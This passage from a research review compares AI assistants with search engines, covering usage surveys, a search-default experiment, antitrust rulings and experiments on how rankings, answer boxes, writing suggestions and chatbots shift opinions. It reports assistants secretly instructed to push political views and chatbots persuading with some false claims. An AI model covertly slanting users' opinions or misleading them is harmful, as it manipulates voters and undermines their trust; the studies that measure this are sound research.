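Some widely quoted figures are even less useful for judging whether people settle on one tool. SparkToro's *New Research*, a company blog post, reports that more than 95 percent of American devices still regularly use search engines, a drop of less than one point in two and a half years, while use of AI tools rose from 8 to 38 percent. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* cites a 95 percent overlap between Google and ChatGPT users. These figures rule out mass abandonment of search, but they would hardly change if everyone searched 40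 percent less, because someone who goes from 100 searches a month to 60 still counts as a user. By volume, assistants are no longer negligible, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT handled one-fifth as many searches as Google.

### Keeping the search engine but losing the sites

A search engine mostly sends people to other sites, so someone who replaces a search with a chat may also stop reaching those sites. Shi and colleagues found that 31.1 percent of Google queries led to a recorded visit to an outside site, against 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions. About three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit through one of its links over the ten months. Some of the gap arises because people ask ChatGPT to do things that need no website, such as drafting a letter. But the gap stayed about as large when Shi and colleagues compared the same household's use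 of both tools in similar browsing contexts, judged by the other sites it visited within fifteen minutes.

Clicks were most common when people were also browsing sites for software developers, where 13.6 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit, and among the least common when they were browsing reference sites. This makes sense if programmers need the original documentation but people who want a date or a definition are satisfied with ChatGPT's answer.

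The visits that ChatGPT did generate went to a wider range of sites than Google's. Google's outgoing traffic scored about three and a half times as high on a standard index of concentration, because so much of it went to large sites such as Reddit and Amazon. This counts against the idea that assistants send everyone to the same few sites. However, individual households did not spread their visits more widely when they used ChatGPT, so the variety came from different households going to different sites. The index also covers only the pages people opened, which may not be the ones that shaped the answer.

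Sites funded by advertising received a smaller share of visits from ChatGPT than from Google, by 27.5 percentage points. These sites lose money when people read an answer without clicking through, which threatens the supply of independent sources that assistants draw on.

People who never open an assistant can have a similar experience, because search engines now write their own answers. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked on links roughly half as often when an AI summary appeared above the results. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1 percent of visits. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, since Google tends to show them for questions that a short text can answer, and people might have clicked less on those anyway. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, six in ten said they read such summaries (Gottfried, Bishop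 and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*).

These summaries make the browsing studies harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues count a Google search as conventional search, and Iannelli and Ai leave Google's built-in AI out of their count of assistants. Someone who reads a summary and closes the page therefore still counts as a search user in both studies, even though Google now words the answer.

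### News, work and other tasks

A provider's framing could matter most for elections when the subject is news, but chatbots have barely begun to replace other news sources. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 percent of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent in 2025, but only 1 percent call AI their main source. The figures come from the survey for the Reuters Institute (2026) digital news report, which covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Press Gazette notes that the use of chatbots for news isn't rising in Britain or the United States.

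People who get news from chatbots mostly add them to their existing sources. Eighteen percent of the most intensive news consumers get news this way, compared with 7 percent of those who get news once a day. Users most often ask chatbots follow-up questions, and about a third ask whether a news source is reliable. Even if a reader keeps all her newspapers, an assistant used this way influences how much she believes each of them.

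About 4 percent of all respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story. That is nearly half of the 9 percent who use chatbots for news. The browsing records show a much lower rate, so people may overstate how often they click. The comparison is rough, though, because people who use chatbots for news are unusually keen news readers, and Shi and colleagues counted sessions of every kind.

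People have shifted further to chatbots for other tasks. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about half of American adults used chatbots. Around four in ten adults used them to look for information, and 38 percent of employed adults used them for work. A quarter or fewer of all adults used them for each of several other purposes, such as making images or getting medical advice, and 13 percent used them for news.

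OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard classified 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025. Tech Digest reports that information-seeking rose from 14 percent of conversations to 24 percent in a year, and that information-seeking, practical guidance and writing together made up 77 percent. So people use one product for many purposes, and a growing share of that use is looking things up, the purpose closest to search. But a provider's records start when a person opens its product, so they don't show whether she would otherwise have used a search engine, asked a colleague or not bothered.

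A question in the Reuters Institute survey comes closer to measuring dependence on one tool for everything. Among the small group of people who use chatbots for news, 24 percent said one reason was that chatbots are the first place they go for most things. None of these surveys or logs shows whether people stopped using their old programs for maps, spreadsheets or code editing. The evidence for replacement is therefore good for some kinds of search, weak for news and mostly missing for the bookkeeper's other tools.

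### How many assistants people use

Most counts suggest that people try several assistants but use few in any one week. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44 percent of adults in the February survey use ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini, 17 percent Copilot and 14 percent Meta AI. The shares for all brands add up to 116 percent of adults, and only about half of adults use any chatbot, so the average user has a little over two.

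The number is lower over a single week. Ipsos (2026) polled 2,021 American adults in early March for the research group Epoch AI, and the shares who had used each service in the past week add up to about 85 percent. Half of adults had used at least one, according to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), so users averaged 1.7 services each. Many could still have used only one, since the average would be the same if half of users used a single service and the other half averaged 2.4. The Decoder reports that about 20 percent of people who visit ChatGPT's website in a given week also use Gemini that week.

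PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* describes people switching assistants by task. This spreads a person's dependence over more than one provider, but it doesn't give her a second opinion. If the bookkeeper always shops with Gemini and always asks ChatGPT about tax, she still gets only one answer to each question. *One Is Not Enough* (2026) studies people who combine several models within one task and have to reconcile conflicting outputs. They do get a second opinion, unless the assistants share a model or an index.

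Heavy users are probably overrepresented among them. PYMNTS (2026) found that "power users" test several assistants, while light users tend to settle on one. So the people most likely to rely on one assistant may be those with the least experience of how assistants go wrong.

### A field experiment on why Google stays dominant

Search is the best-studied case of people staying with one information tool when free alternatives are a few clicks away. Google has about 90 percent of the world market. People might stay because its results are better or because frictions keep them from leaving. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to distinguish between these explanations.

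Their model starts from the *default*, the search engine that a browser uses unless someone changes the setting. In a slightly simplified notation, the rival's share among people who start with the other engine is

rival's share = (1 − *φ*) × *S*(*Δ* − *c*).

*φ* is the fraction of people who never think about the choice. *Δ* is how good the rival seems, compared with the default, to people who haven't used it. *c* is the trouble of switching, spread over the time a person expects to benefit. *S* is the fraction of people whose personal attachment to the default is too weak to outweigh the other factors. The default can therefore keep users without being better if they never think about the choice, wrongly believe the rival is poor, or find switching too much trouble.

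Suppose 30 percent of people would prefer the rival if they knew it well. If a third of them never consider the choice, the rival gets 20 percent. If half of the rest also wrongly think the rival is worse, its share falls to 10 percent. An observer who saw only market shares could not tell which friction had reduced the rival's share, or whether any had.

In March and April 2024, Allcott and colleagues recruited desktop users from Prolific, an online survey panel, and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final sample had 1,461 people, of whom 96 percent used Google. They randomly assigned the Google users to the following groups.

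| Group | What participants did | Bing's share of searches afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Read instructions about bookmarks | About 1% |
| Active Choice | Chose a default search engine and set it, with guidance | 2.5% in the last week |
| Switch Bonus | Received an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then made an active choice | 22% in the last week |
| Default Change | Received an offer of $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then got no further prompt | About 40% from the fourth week |

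The shares include people who turned the money down. All the groups began with practically no Bing use.

Making people choose a search engine removes inattention and nearly all the trouble of switching, but does not change their beliefs. Among Google users, it raised Bing's share from 0.7 percent to 1.9 percent. Most of those who thought about the question still wanted Google. The effect was larger among Bing users, where Google's share rose from 3.8 percent to 18 percent. Defaults therefore also keep some people on the less popular product.

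The Switch Bonus group faced the same choice after two weeks of using Bing. Of those who had switched for $10, 33 percent kept Bing after the payments ended. This group differs from the Active Choice group in its experience with Bing, so the difference in Bing's share measures the effect of learning about Bing or getting used to it. In an exit survey of those who stayed, 66 percent said that Bing was better than they had expected and 57 percent said that they had got used to it; respondents could give both reasons. Ratings of Bing's overall quality relative to Google's also rose, closing about a third of the initial gap.

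People in the Default Change group had also tried Bing, though for only two days, and they never had to choose again. Their much higher final share of Bing use points to inattention, although some had come to like Bing. In the exit survey, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, while 38 percent said they wanted to keep Bing.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted the model to all the groups at once. They estimate that 34 percent of users never consider which search engine to use, and that the cost of switching is less than half a cent per two weeks. Before trying Bing, the typical Chrome user would need $3.20 to use it for two weeks, and after trying it, $2.99. That 21-cent difference could matter because many people are close to indifferent between the two search engines. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31 percent during the paid period. Others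 were very attached to Google, and even $25 raised Bing's share only to 74 percent.

The model predicts that Bing's share of American desktop search would rise from 11 to 24 percent if all three frictions disappeared. Google would still have about three-quarters of the market because most people prefer it. The frictions also interact. Very few Chrome users want to leave Google, so inattention among them does little direct harm to Bing. The default hurts Bing mainly by keeping people from trying it, so they never correct their low opinion of it.

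The participants were younger and better educated than American adults in general, and people who take surveys for pay may react more to small sums. The experiment left out phones, where switching may be harder. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google in litigation.

### What the US court and the European Commission found

In August 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. Google had paid Apple, Samsung, Mozilla, phone carriers and others to make its search engine the default on their devices and browsers. Allcott and colleagues put the payments at 26 billion dollars a year. The court found that these contracts covered about half of American searches and worked as exclusive deals, even though users could change the setting. Rivals lost users and the query data that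 might have helped them improve.

The experiment supports the court on the power of defaults but gives less support to the argument about data. Using Bing's own logs, Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise the click rate on Bing's top result only from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. They call this part of their work more speculative, and the estimate leaves out other advantages of size, such as a larger web index.

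The European Commission had already found, in its 2017 Shopping decision, that Google displayed its own price-comparison service prominently in search results while its algorithms pushed rival services down. Ordering results this way frames the information even if every listed price is correct. In its 2018 Android decision, the Commission found that Google had required phone makers to preinstall its search app and Chrome browser if they wanted its app store. It also objected to payments for installing only Google's search engine and to limits on selling phones with unapproved versions of Android. An EU court later rejected the finding about the payments but upheld most of the decision.

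An assistant could favor its provider's services in the same way, with less chance of being noticed. A determined user can still find a demoted shop on a later page of search results, but if an assistant names three printers and leaves out a fourth, the user has no later page to check.

### Whether assistants will hold people as search did

The first problem with comparing assistants to search engines is that assistants are harder to switch. Someone who changes search engines loses almost nothing, because the new one can answer her next query as well as if she had used it for years. A general assistant may have stored notes about her clients, her writing style and her half-finished projects. It may also have access to her email, calendar and files, and she would have to grant that access again to a rival. *One Is Not Enough* cites earlier research which found that people have difficulty carrying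 context from one platform to another.

Suppose the bookkeeper thinks a rival assistant would be worth $2 more every two weeks, or $52 a year. If she needs four hours to explain her work to the new assistant, and she values an hour at $25, switching costs her $100. She would need nearly two years to recover that, so she might sensibly stay with the assistant she likes less. With a search engine, she would switch at once. The cost also grows as she uses the assistant for more tasks, because each task adds something to rebuild. She would avoid much of the cost if she could take her stored notes with her.

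Beliefs about quality probably matter less for chatbots than they did in search. Most Google users in the experiment had little recent experience of Bing, whereas the average chatbot user has tried more than one chatbot. Trying a rival assistant is free and takes a minute. The rivals are also strong. A February article in Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1 to 45.3 percent in a year, while Gemini's rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent. Google's lead in search has been far more stable.

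A falling share doesn't prove that people are leaving, though. PPC Land reports that the proportion of American adults who had used no AI platform in the past week dropped from 48 to 35 percent between February and May 2026. In a market growing that fast, ChatGPT could lose share without losing any users if newcomers started elsewhere. Lock-in is easier to detect once growth slows and providers have to take customers from each other. Opinions can also go out of date, since someone who tried Gemini in 2024 and disliked it knows little about the current version.

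Inattention probably affects which AI assistant people use, especially on phones, as it does with search engines. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* reports that among people who had used a phone's built-in assistant, 40 percent had used ChatGPT, 40 percent Gemini and 37 percent the older Google Assistant. It attributes much of this to what the phone offers by default. Because Google plans to replace Google Assistant with Gemini, millions of people can acquire a general assistant without choosing one.

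Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it easier to start a competing service. A small company can build an assistant on one without paying for training, and a cautious firm can run one on its own computers. This weakens any single model maker's hold, but it doesn't move a user's stored history to the new service or put that service's app on the home screen of a new phone.

Easy switching restrains a provider only if people leave when the answers get worse, and the search experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do. For some of the people paid to try Bing, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each page. They clicked on fewer results and rated Bing lower than other participants did, but their use of Bing after the paid period fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop was too small to distinguish from chance, though the true drop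 could have been as large as 9 points. These people could see that the useful link was at the bottom of the page, whereas a user whose assistant describes a pension reform in slightly alarming terms has no such sign that anything is wrong.

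## Controlled experiments: how ranking, single answers and wording change opinions

Experiments can test whether a slightly alarming account of a pension reform changes readers' opinions more than a calmer one. Researchers randomly assign people to read one version or the other, then compare their opinions. Browsing records can't show this, because nobody knows what the same reader would have thought after reading the other version. Researchers have run such experiments on systems that make more and more of the reader's choices: search engines order a list, answer boxes pick one reply, summaries also choose the words, writing assistants propose the user's next sentence, and chatbots answer objections.

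### The order of a list

Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, reported five experiments in the United States and India, with 4,556 participants in total according to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper from the same laboratory. Participants read short introductions to the candidates in an election and said whom they would vote for, then researched the candidates on a mock search engine and answered again. In the American experiments, everyone could open the same 30 web pages. One group saw pages favoring one candidate first, another saw pages favoring the opponent first, and a control group saw the two kinds alternating. Since only the order differed, any effect came from framing and not from false or missing information.

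Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more". This number is easy to misread. It refers to what they call *vote manipulation power*, the percentage rise in the number of people who support whichever candidate their search results favored:

vote manipulation power = (supporters after − supporters before) / supporters before.

If 50 people in a group of 100 support a candidate before searching and 60 do afterwards, support has risen by 20 percent (10/50), but by only 10 percentage points.

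Zweig objects in *Watching the watchers* that the formula pools both candidates' gains, although a real manipulator would back only one. In the first experiment, support for one candidate rose from 8 to 22 among the 34 people whose results favored her, while support for her rival rose from 23 to 24 in his group of 34. The formula divides the combined gain of 15 by the initial total of 31 to give 48 percent, which matches neither candidate's gain. Pooling distorts the result less when the two gains are similar and the race starts tied. A move from 50–50 to 60–40 creates a lead of 20 points, and the vote manipulation power is also 20 percent.

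The Indian experiment was the most realistic, because its 2,150 participants knew the three candidates and a real election was near. By Zweig's calculation, the favored candidates gained 2 to 4 percent of the people in their groups. The vote manipulation power was 10.6 percent. Epstein and Robertson got 19.8 percent, the source of the headline figure of 20 percent, by leaving out people who had moved away from the favored candidate. They reasoned that a search engine could learn not to show such people the biased ranking. The often quoted 80 percent comes from one demographic subgroup among the many they examined. A gain of 2 to 4 percent could still decide a close election, but the experiment had no control group to show how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

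In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the American design with the 2015 British election and tested warnings. They divided 3,600 people, most of them American, equally among three versions. Without a warning, the vote manipulation power was 39.0 percent, close to the 37.1 percent in the original 2015 experiment. A banner stating which candidate the ranking favored cut it to 22.1 percent, and adding a label beside every result cut it to 13.8 percent. The effect disappeared only when pages favoring the two candidates alternated.

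Without a warning, only 8.1 percent of participants wrote anything suggesting they had noticed the slant. These participants moved further toward the favored candidate than the others did. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, a close replication from the same laboratory, suggests that one reason may be too much faith in computer output. The most careful readers may also have been both more likely to notice the slant and more exposed to the one-sided pages.

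The effect seems to shrink when people know the candidates. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked American participants about an old Australian election. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) used Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton as the candidates, with data from May 2016, and included only people who had not yet decided how to vote.

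| Election | Participants' familiarity with the candidates, from 1 to 10 | Vote manipulation power after one biased search |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2010 | 1.8 and 2.3 | 44.1% |
| Britain, 2015 | 2.8 and 5.2 | 39.0% |
| United States, 2016 | 8.0 and 8.1 | 11.5% and 14.3% in two groups |
| India, before a real election | Participants knew all three | 10.6% |

The experiments differed in other ways too, and within the British one familiarity had no consistent effect. But the pattern makes sense, since a person who knows nothing about two politicians can judge them only by the search results. Epstein also took part in every experiment in the table. His laboratory's papers list several full and partial replications, so the existence of the effect is fairly certain. Its size outside the laboratory is much less certain, because participants could not reword their query, saw no campaign advertising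 and answered the final questions as soon as they stopped searching.

### One answer instead of a list

Epstein and colleagues then tested what happens when the system picks an answer. The search results alternated between the two Australian candidates, but some people saw a box above the list with a statement such as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate". The vote manipulation power among the 119 people who saw a biased box was 38.6 percent, about as high as for a biased ranking, even though each box linked to a source. But their ratings of how much they liked and trusted the candidates did not change significantly. They knew almost nothing about either politician and had to choose one, so they may have used the box as a tiebreaker.

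The vote manipulation power was 48.7 percent when the box favored the same candidate as the list and 44.1 percent when there was no box, a difference that chance could explain. But people who saw the box opened fewer results, 3.35 on average instead of 4.25. A direct answer may therefore also influence people by ending their search early.

In the experiment most like using an assistant, 1,138 people chose questions from a list and heard spoken replies from an imitation of Amazon's Alexa. One reply biased toward one candidate produced a vote manipulation power of 43.8 percent, compared with 59.5 percent for four replies and 65.8 percent for six. In some groups, the second reply favored the other candidate to disguise the bias. This made almost no difference among people who heard four replies, but it lowered the figure for six replies to 50 percent.

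These replies went beyond framing. Epstein and colleagues wrote nearly identical replies for both sides and swapped the names. Some people heard that Scott Morrison wanted closer ties with the United States while Bill Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China, and others heard the reverse. The two versions are unlikely to both be accurate. The experiment therefore measures how far an assistant can move uninformed listeners by telling them things they can't check, which is a greater power than choosing among true statements.

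### Whether repeated pushes add up

A person who uses one assistant all day hears from the same source many times. If that source is slanted, its small effects on opinion could add up, whereas eight tools from different companies might be slanted in different directions. In the Trump and Clinton experiment, the vote manipulation power was 14.3 percent after one biased search, 20.2 percent after two and 22.6 percent after three. The third search added almost nothing to the strength of people's preferences, as the average shift toward the favored candidate on an 11-point scale was 0.40 points after one search, 0.58 after two and 0.60 after three.

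Spoken replies had far larger effects. The vote manipulation power was 72.1 percent after one round with the imitation Alexa, 91.2 percent after two and 98.6 percent after three. In an evenly split group, a shift that large would leave almost nobody supporting the other candidate. Epstein and colleagues did not preregister these experiments, meaning they did not publicly commit to their methods before collecting data. Participants also answered the same voting questions after every round, which may have revealed what the researchers hoped to find.

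Separate research supports the general idea. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves, in several kinds of task. But every exposure in the election experiments concerned the same two candidates, whereas an assistant that handles a bookkeeper's taxes, shopping and letters will discuss any one political question much less often.

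### A summary that nobody meant to slant

The search researchers deliberately favored a candidate. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, instead tested whether an AI model's ordinary wording can change readers' opinions when nobody tells it to persuade. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some people read text from Wikipedia. Others read a summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read GPT-4o summaries deliberately framed as liberal or conservative. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

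Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default AI summary, 3.67 after the liberal version and 3.36 after the conservative one. Compared with Wikipedia, the default summary thus had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal one. A gap of 0.10 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step along the scale.

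Two accurate accounts had different effects, but the comparison can't establish which was neutral, because Wikipedia's editors also select and order facts. Shu and colleagues have some further evidence of a slant in GPT-4o, which also tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way, even with simpler instructions. However, they found no significant effect of the default summary when they analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but the main result still looks fragile.

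If the result holds for other subjects and models, a provider could influence opinion without meaning to. For example, a company that switched models to save money could change how millions of readers think about strikes.

### Suggestions while writing

Writing assistants affect text that users regard as their own. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues studied this in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The work was first described in the preprint *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* and was published in Science Advances in March 2026. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, while others received autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had biased toward one side. Someone who typed "In my view" might see a suggestion calling the death penalty unconstitutional.

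Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who received biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. That is more than twice the effect of the deliberately slanted history summaries, although the topics and questions differed. People who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. About three-quarters of those who received AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

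Biased suggestions also changed people's opinions more than ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, which explains that people come to believe what they have written. That explanation is incomplete if people who rejected every suggestion also changed their opinions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation that fits them better. It found that people who write with an AI stop searching their own memory for ideas and instead judge and develop the ideas on the screen. Someone who rejects a suggestion about the constitution has still spent time thinking about the constitution, and may never get to the argument she would have thought of alone.

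Warning participants about the AI's bias did not prevent the shift, whether the warning came before or after they wrote. Warnings have worked better in other studies, where banners roughly halved the effect of biased search rankings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss economic policy with ChatGPT, and found it less persuasive when they had told people that its training data favored the opposing party. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings reduce how much of an AI system's bias people pick up. Perhaps a warning helps when people can see that they are reading an argument or a ranking and can discount it, but they may not recognize a half-finished sentence as an argument.

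How long the autocomplete effect lasts is uncertain, since participants gave their opinions straight after writing. An earlier paper, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), says the shift it found was probably temporary and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising. People who write with an assistant every day would be influenced again each time, though seldom on the same political question.

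### A conversation that argues back

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on persuasion by chatbots. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the treatment groups, the researchers instructed the model to change the person's mind.

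A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's opinions 2.94 points (41 percent) further than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52 percent). A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point. Most of the effect in these experiments came from arguments that would have worked on almost anyone, which is relevant to the common worry that a general assistant's memory of a user would make it uniquely persuasive.

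Hackenburg and colleagues also found that persuasiveness varied widely with *post-training*, the stage at which a developer adjusts a finished model's behavior. In one test, they generated at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to choose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with or above one version of the much larger GPT-4o. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, although they were thought to be the same size. OpenAI may not have intended this. But a provider controls post-training, and its customers would see the same brand name before and after a change. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

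A study published in Nature the same month tested chatbots during real election campaigns. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes its American experiment, in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that this shift, measured on a 100-point scale, is considerably larger than campaigns usually achieve with video advertisements. Science Media Centre Spain adds that the study also covered Canada and Poland, where the models again relied mainly on making many factual claims, some of them false. Harris and Trump were already familiar to voters, unlike the Australian politicians in the search experiments.

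Changes in what people do may be harder to sustain than changes in what they say. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with professional canvassers who had raised money for Save the Children. Claude was more persuasive on the day, but about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

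### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these studies, the researchers arranged for participants to encounter the political message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built one with web search, file uploads and a phone app, and gave 3,160 registered voters from three American states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of the voters used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

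This covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. Some of the other participants had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues calculated the effect on a hypothetical vote about paying everyone $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted 21 percent of votes, while eight weeks of hints shifted about 1 percent, an estimate too uncertain to rule out zero.

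One reason is that the opportunity seldom arose. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers had picked a subject that connects easily to jobs and money and, after five weeks, had added an economics story and suggested topics to the app. But even for people who did get the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The assistant's remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open debate.

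The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. This fits poorly with the steep rises in the repeated-exposure experiments. The effect was larger, at about 0.1, among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey. Velez and colleagues caution against reading this as cause and effect, but it is what one would expect if the effect of each remark faded quickly.

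People in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, but during the eight weeks they sent about as many messages as everyone else. The paid Bing users whose results Allcott and colleagues secretly reversed behaved similarly.

The field experiment shows that it is hard to slip a political argument into conversations about other things, but not that slanted answers to political questions are harmless. When the bookkeeper asks what a pension reform would do, an alarming description would not look out of place. A smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran in the third week is closer to this case. They paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a favorable account and others a balanced one. The favorable account moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three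 weeks later. The default history summary in the experiment by Shu and colleagues had a similar effect, 0.14. So a slanted answer to a question someone has asked may change opinions more than eight weeks of hints but less than a debate.

Such questions are a small part of what people ask. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that, in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 6 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

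### From what is possible to what providers do

The experiments show that order, selection and wording can change opinions, often without people noticing, but not that any provider uses this power. In nearly all of them, the researchers created the slant by reordering pages, writing the answers or instructing a model to argue. Only the default history summaries came from a commercial model that nobody had told to favor a side, and they covered just two events and one model. To learn whether deployed assistants lean in a consistent direction, researchers have to examine what those assistants tell people.

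Effects outside these experiments could be larger or smaller than the ones measured. Many of the experiments used simulators or models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may argue better. In a separate survey experiment by Velez and colleagues, one conversation about basic income with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 shifted people's views by 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek V3.2. A provider could also retrain its model or favor certain sources, whereas the field experiment changed only the assistant's instructions. But few Americans hold firm views on basic income, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. All the measured effects of real chatbots are far below the worst-case bound in Prat's model of media power.

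### Why a small push in one direction can matter

Influence on a whole population depends on whether shifts in individual opinion cancel out. Suppose 400 independent sites have equal audiences, and each moves its readers by 10 points on a 100-point scale, with the direction equally likely to be left or right. Most of these shifts cancel, so the average opinion typically moves by 10 divided by the square root of 400, or half a point. If one assistant replaces all the sites and moves every reader one point to the left, the average moves by the full point, although each reader's opinion changes only a tenth as much.

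More generally, if separate sources each push their readers by *d* in scattered directions and a single source pushes everyone by *u*, the single source typically shifts the average more once it replaces more than (*d*/*u*)² sources, which is 100 in the example. The separate sources may do more harm to individual readers by badly misleading some of them. But they seldom decide a vote, because they mislead other readers in the opposite direction.

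Naaman told Science News that swaying only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania might be enough to change the result of an election. About 7 million people vote there in a presidential election, so this is fewer than three voters in a thousand. Slanted answers that changed one vote in a hundred would be more than enough if they reached every voter. If they reached only the one person in ten who gets news from a chatbot each week, they would change about 7,000 votes, which would matter only in an extremely close race. A rival assistant with the opposite slant would reduce the effect further, but a second assistant built on the same model might well add to it.

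## What AI search shows people: system comparisons and field evidence

Generative search returns a written answer, usually with citations, where people used to get a list of links. Researchers have compared thousands of these answers with those lists. Some of their results suggest that generative search narrows what people see, but a large experiment at a newspaper suggests the opposite.

Part of the conflict comes from the word "narrow", which can mean few topics, few sources, or few positions on a topic. If the bookkeeper reads about ten subjects in one newspaper, her reading has high *topic diversity* but low *source diversity*, because one organization supplied all of it. If she instead reads ten newspapers' accounts of one pension reform, she has many sources but one topic. If all ten newspapers oppose the reform, her reading also has little *viewpoint diversity*.

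### Fewer links and different sites

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares how five systems responded to 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google, covering 11 topics such as music, religion and technology. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini without web search, the same model with web search, Google's AI Overviews (the written answers above its results), Perplexity's search service combined with the Grok model, and Google's ordinary links. The paper examines which sources the systems cite, what kind of language they use, and how faithfully their answers represent the cited sources.

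| | GPT with search | AI Overviews | Perplexity | Google's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one source | 97.0% | 57.8% | 74.5% | 99.8% |
| Median number of sources | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Different sites cited across all questions | 7,606 | 14,279 | 22,562 | 26,891 |
| Share from encyclopedias and reference sites | 27.3% | 10.3% | 13.1% | 11.0% |
| Share from social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 13.4% |

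GPT with search typically cited three sources, while a page of ordinary search results has nine or ten links. It also drew on far fewer sites over the whole set of questions, though this is partly because it cited fewer pages each time.

Huang and colleagues then compared the 100 sites that each system cited most. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of sites on both lists by the number on either list. GPT with search scored 24 percent against AI Overviews and 25 percent against Google's links. Two lists of 100 with 40 sites in common score 40/160, or 25 percent, so GPT with search shared about 40 of its 100 sites with each of the other two. AI Overviews and Google's links scored 68 percent, or about 81 sites in common.

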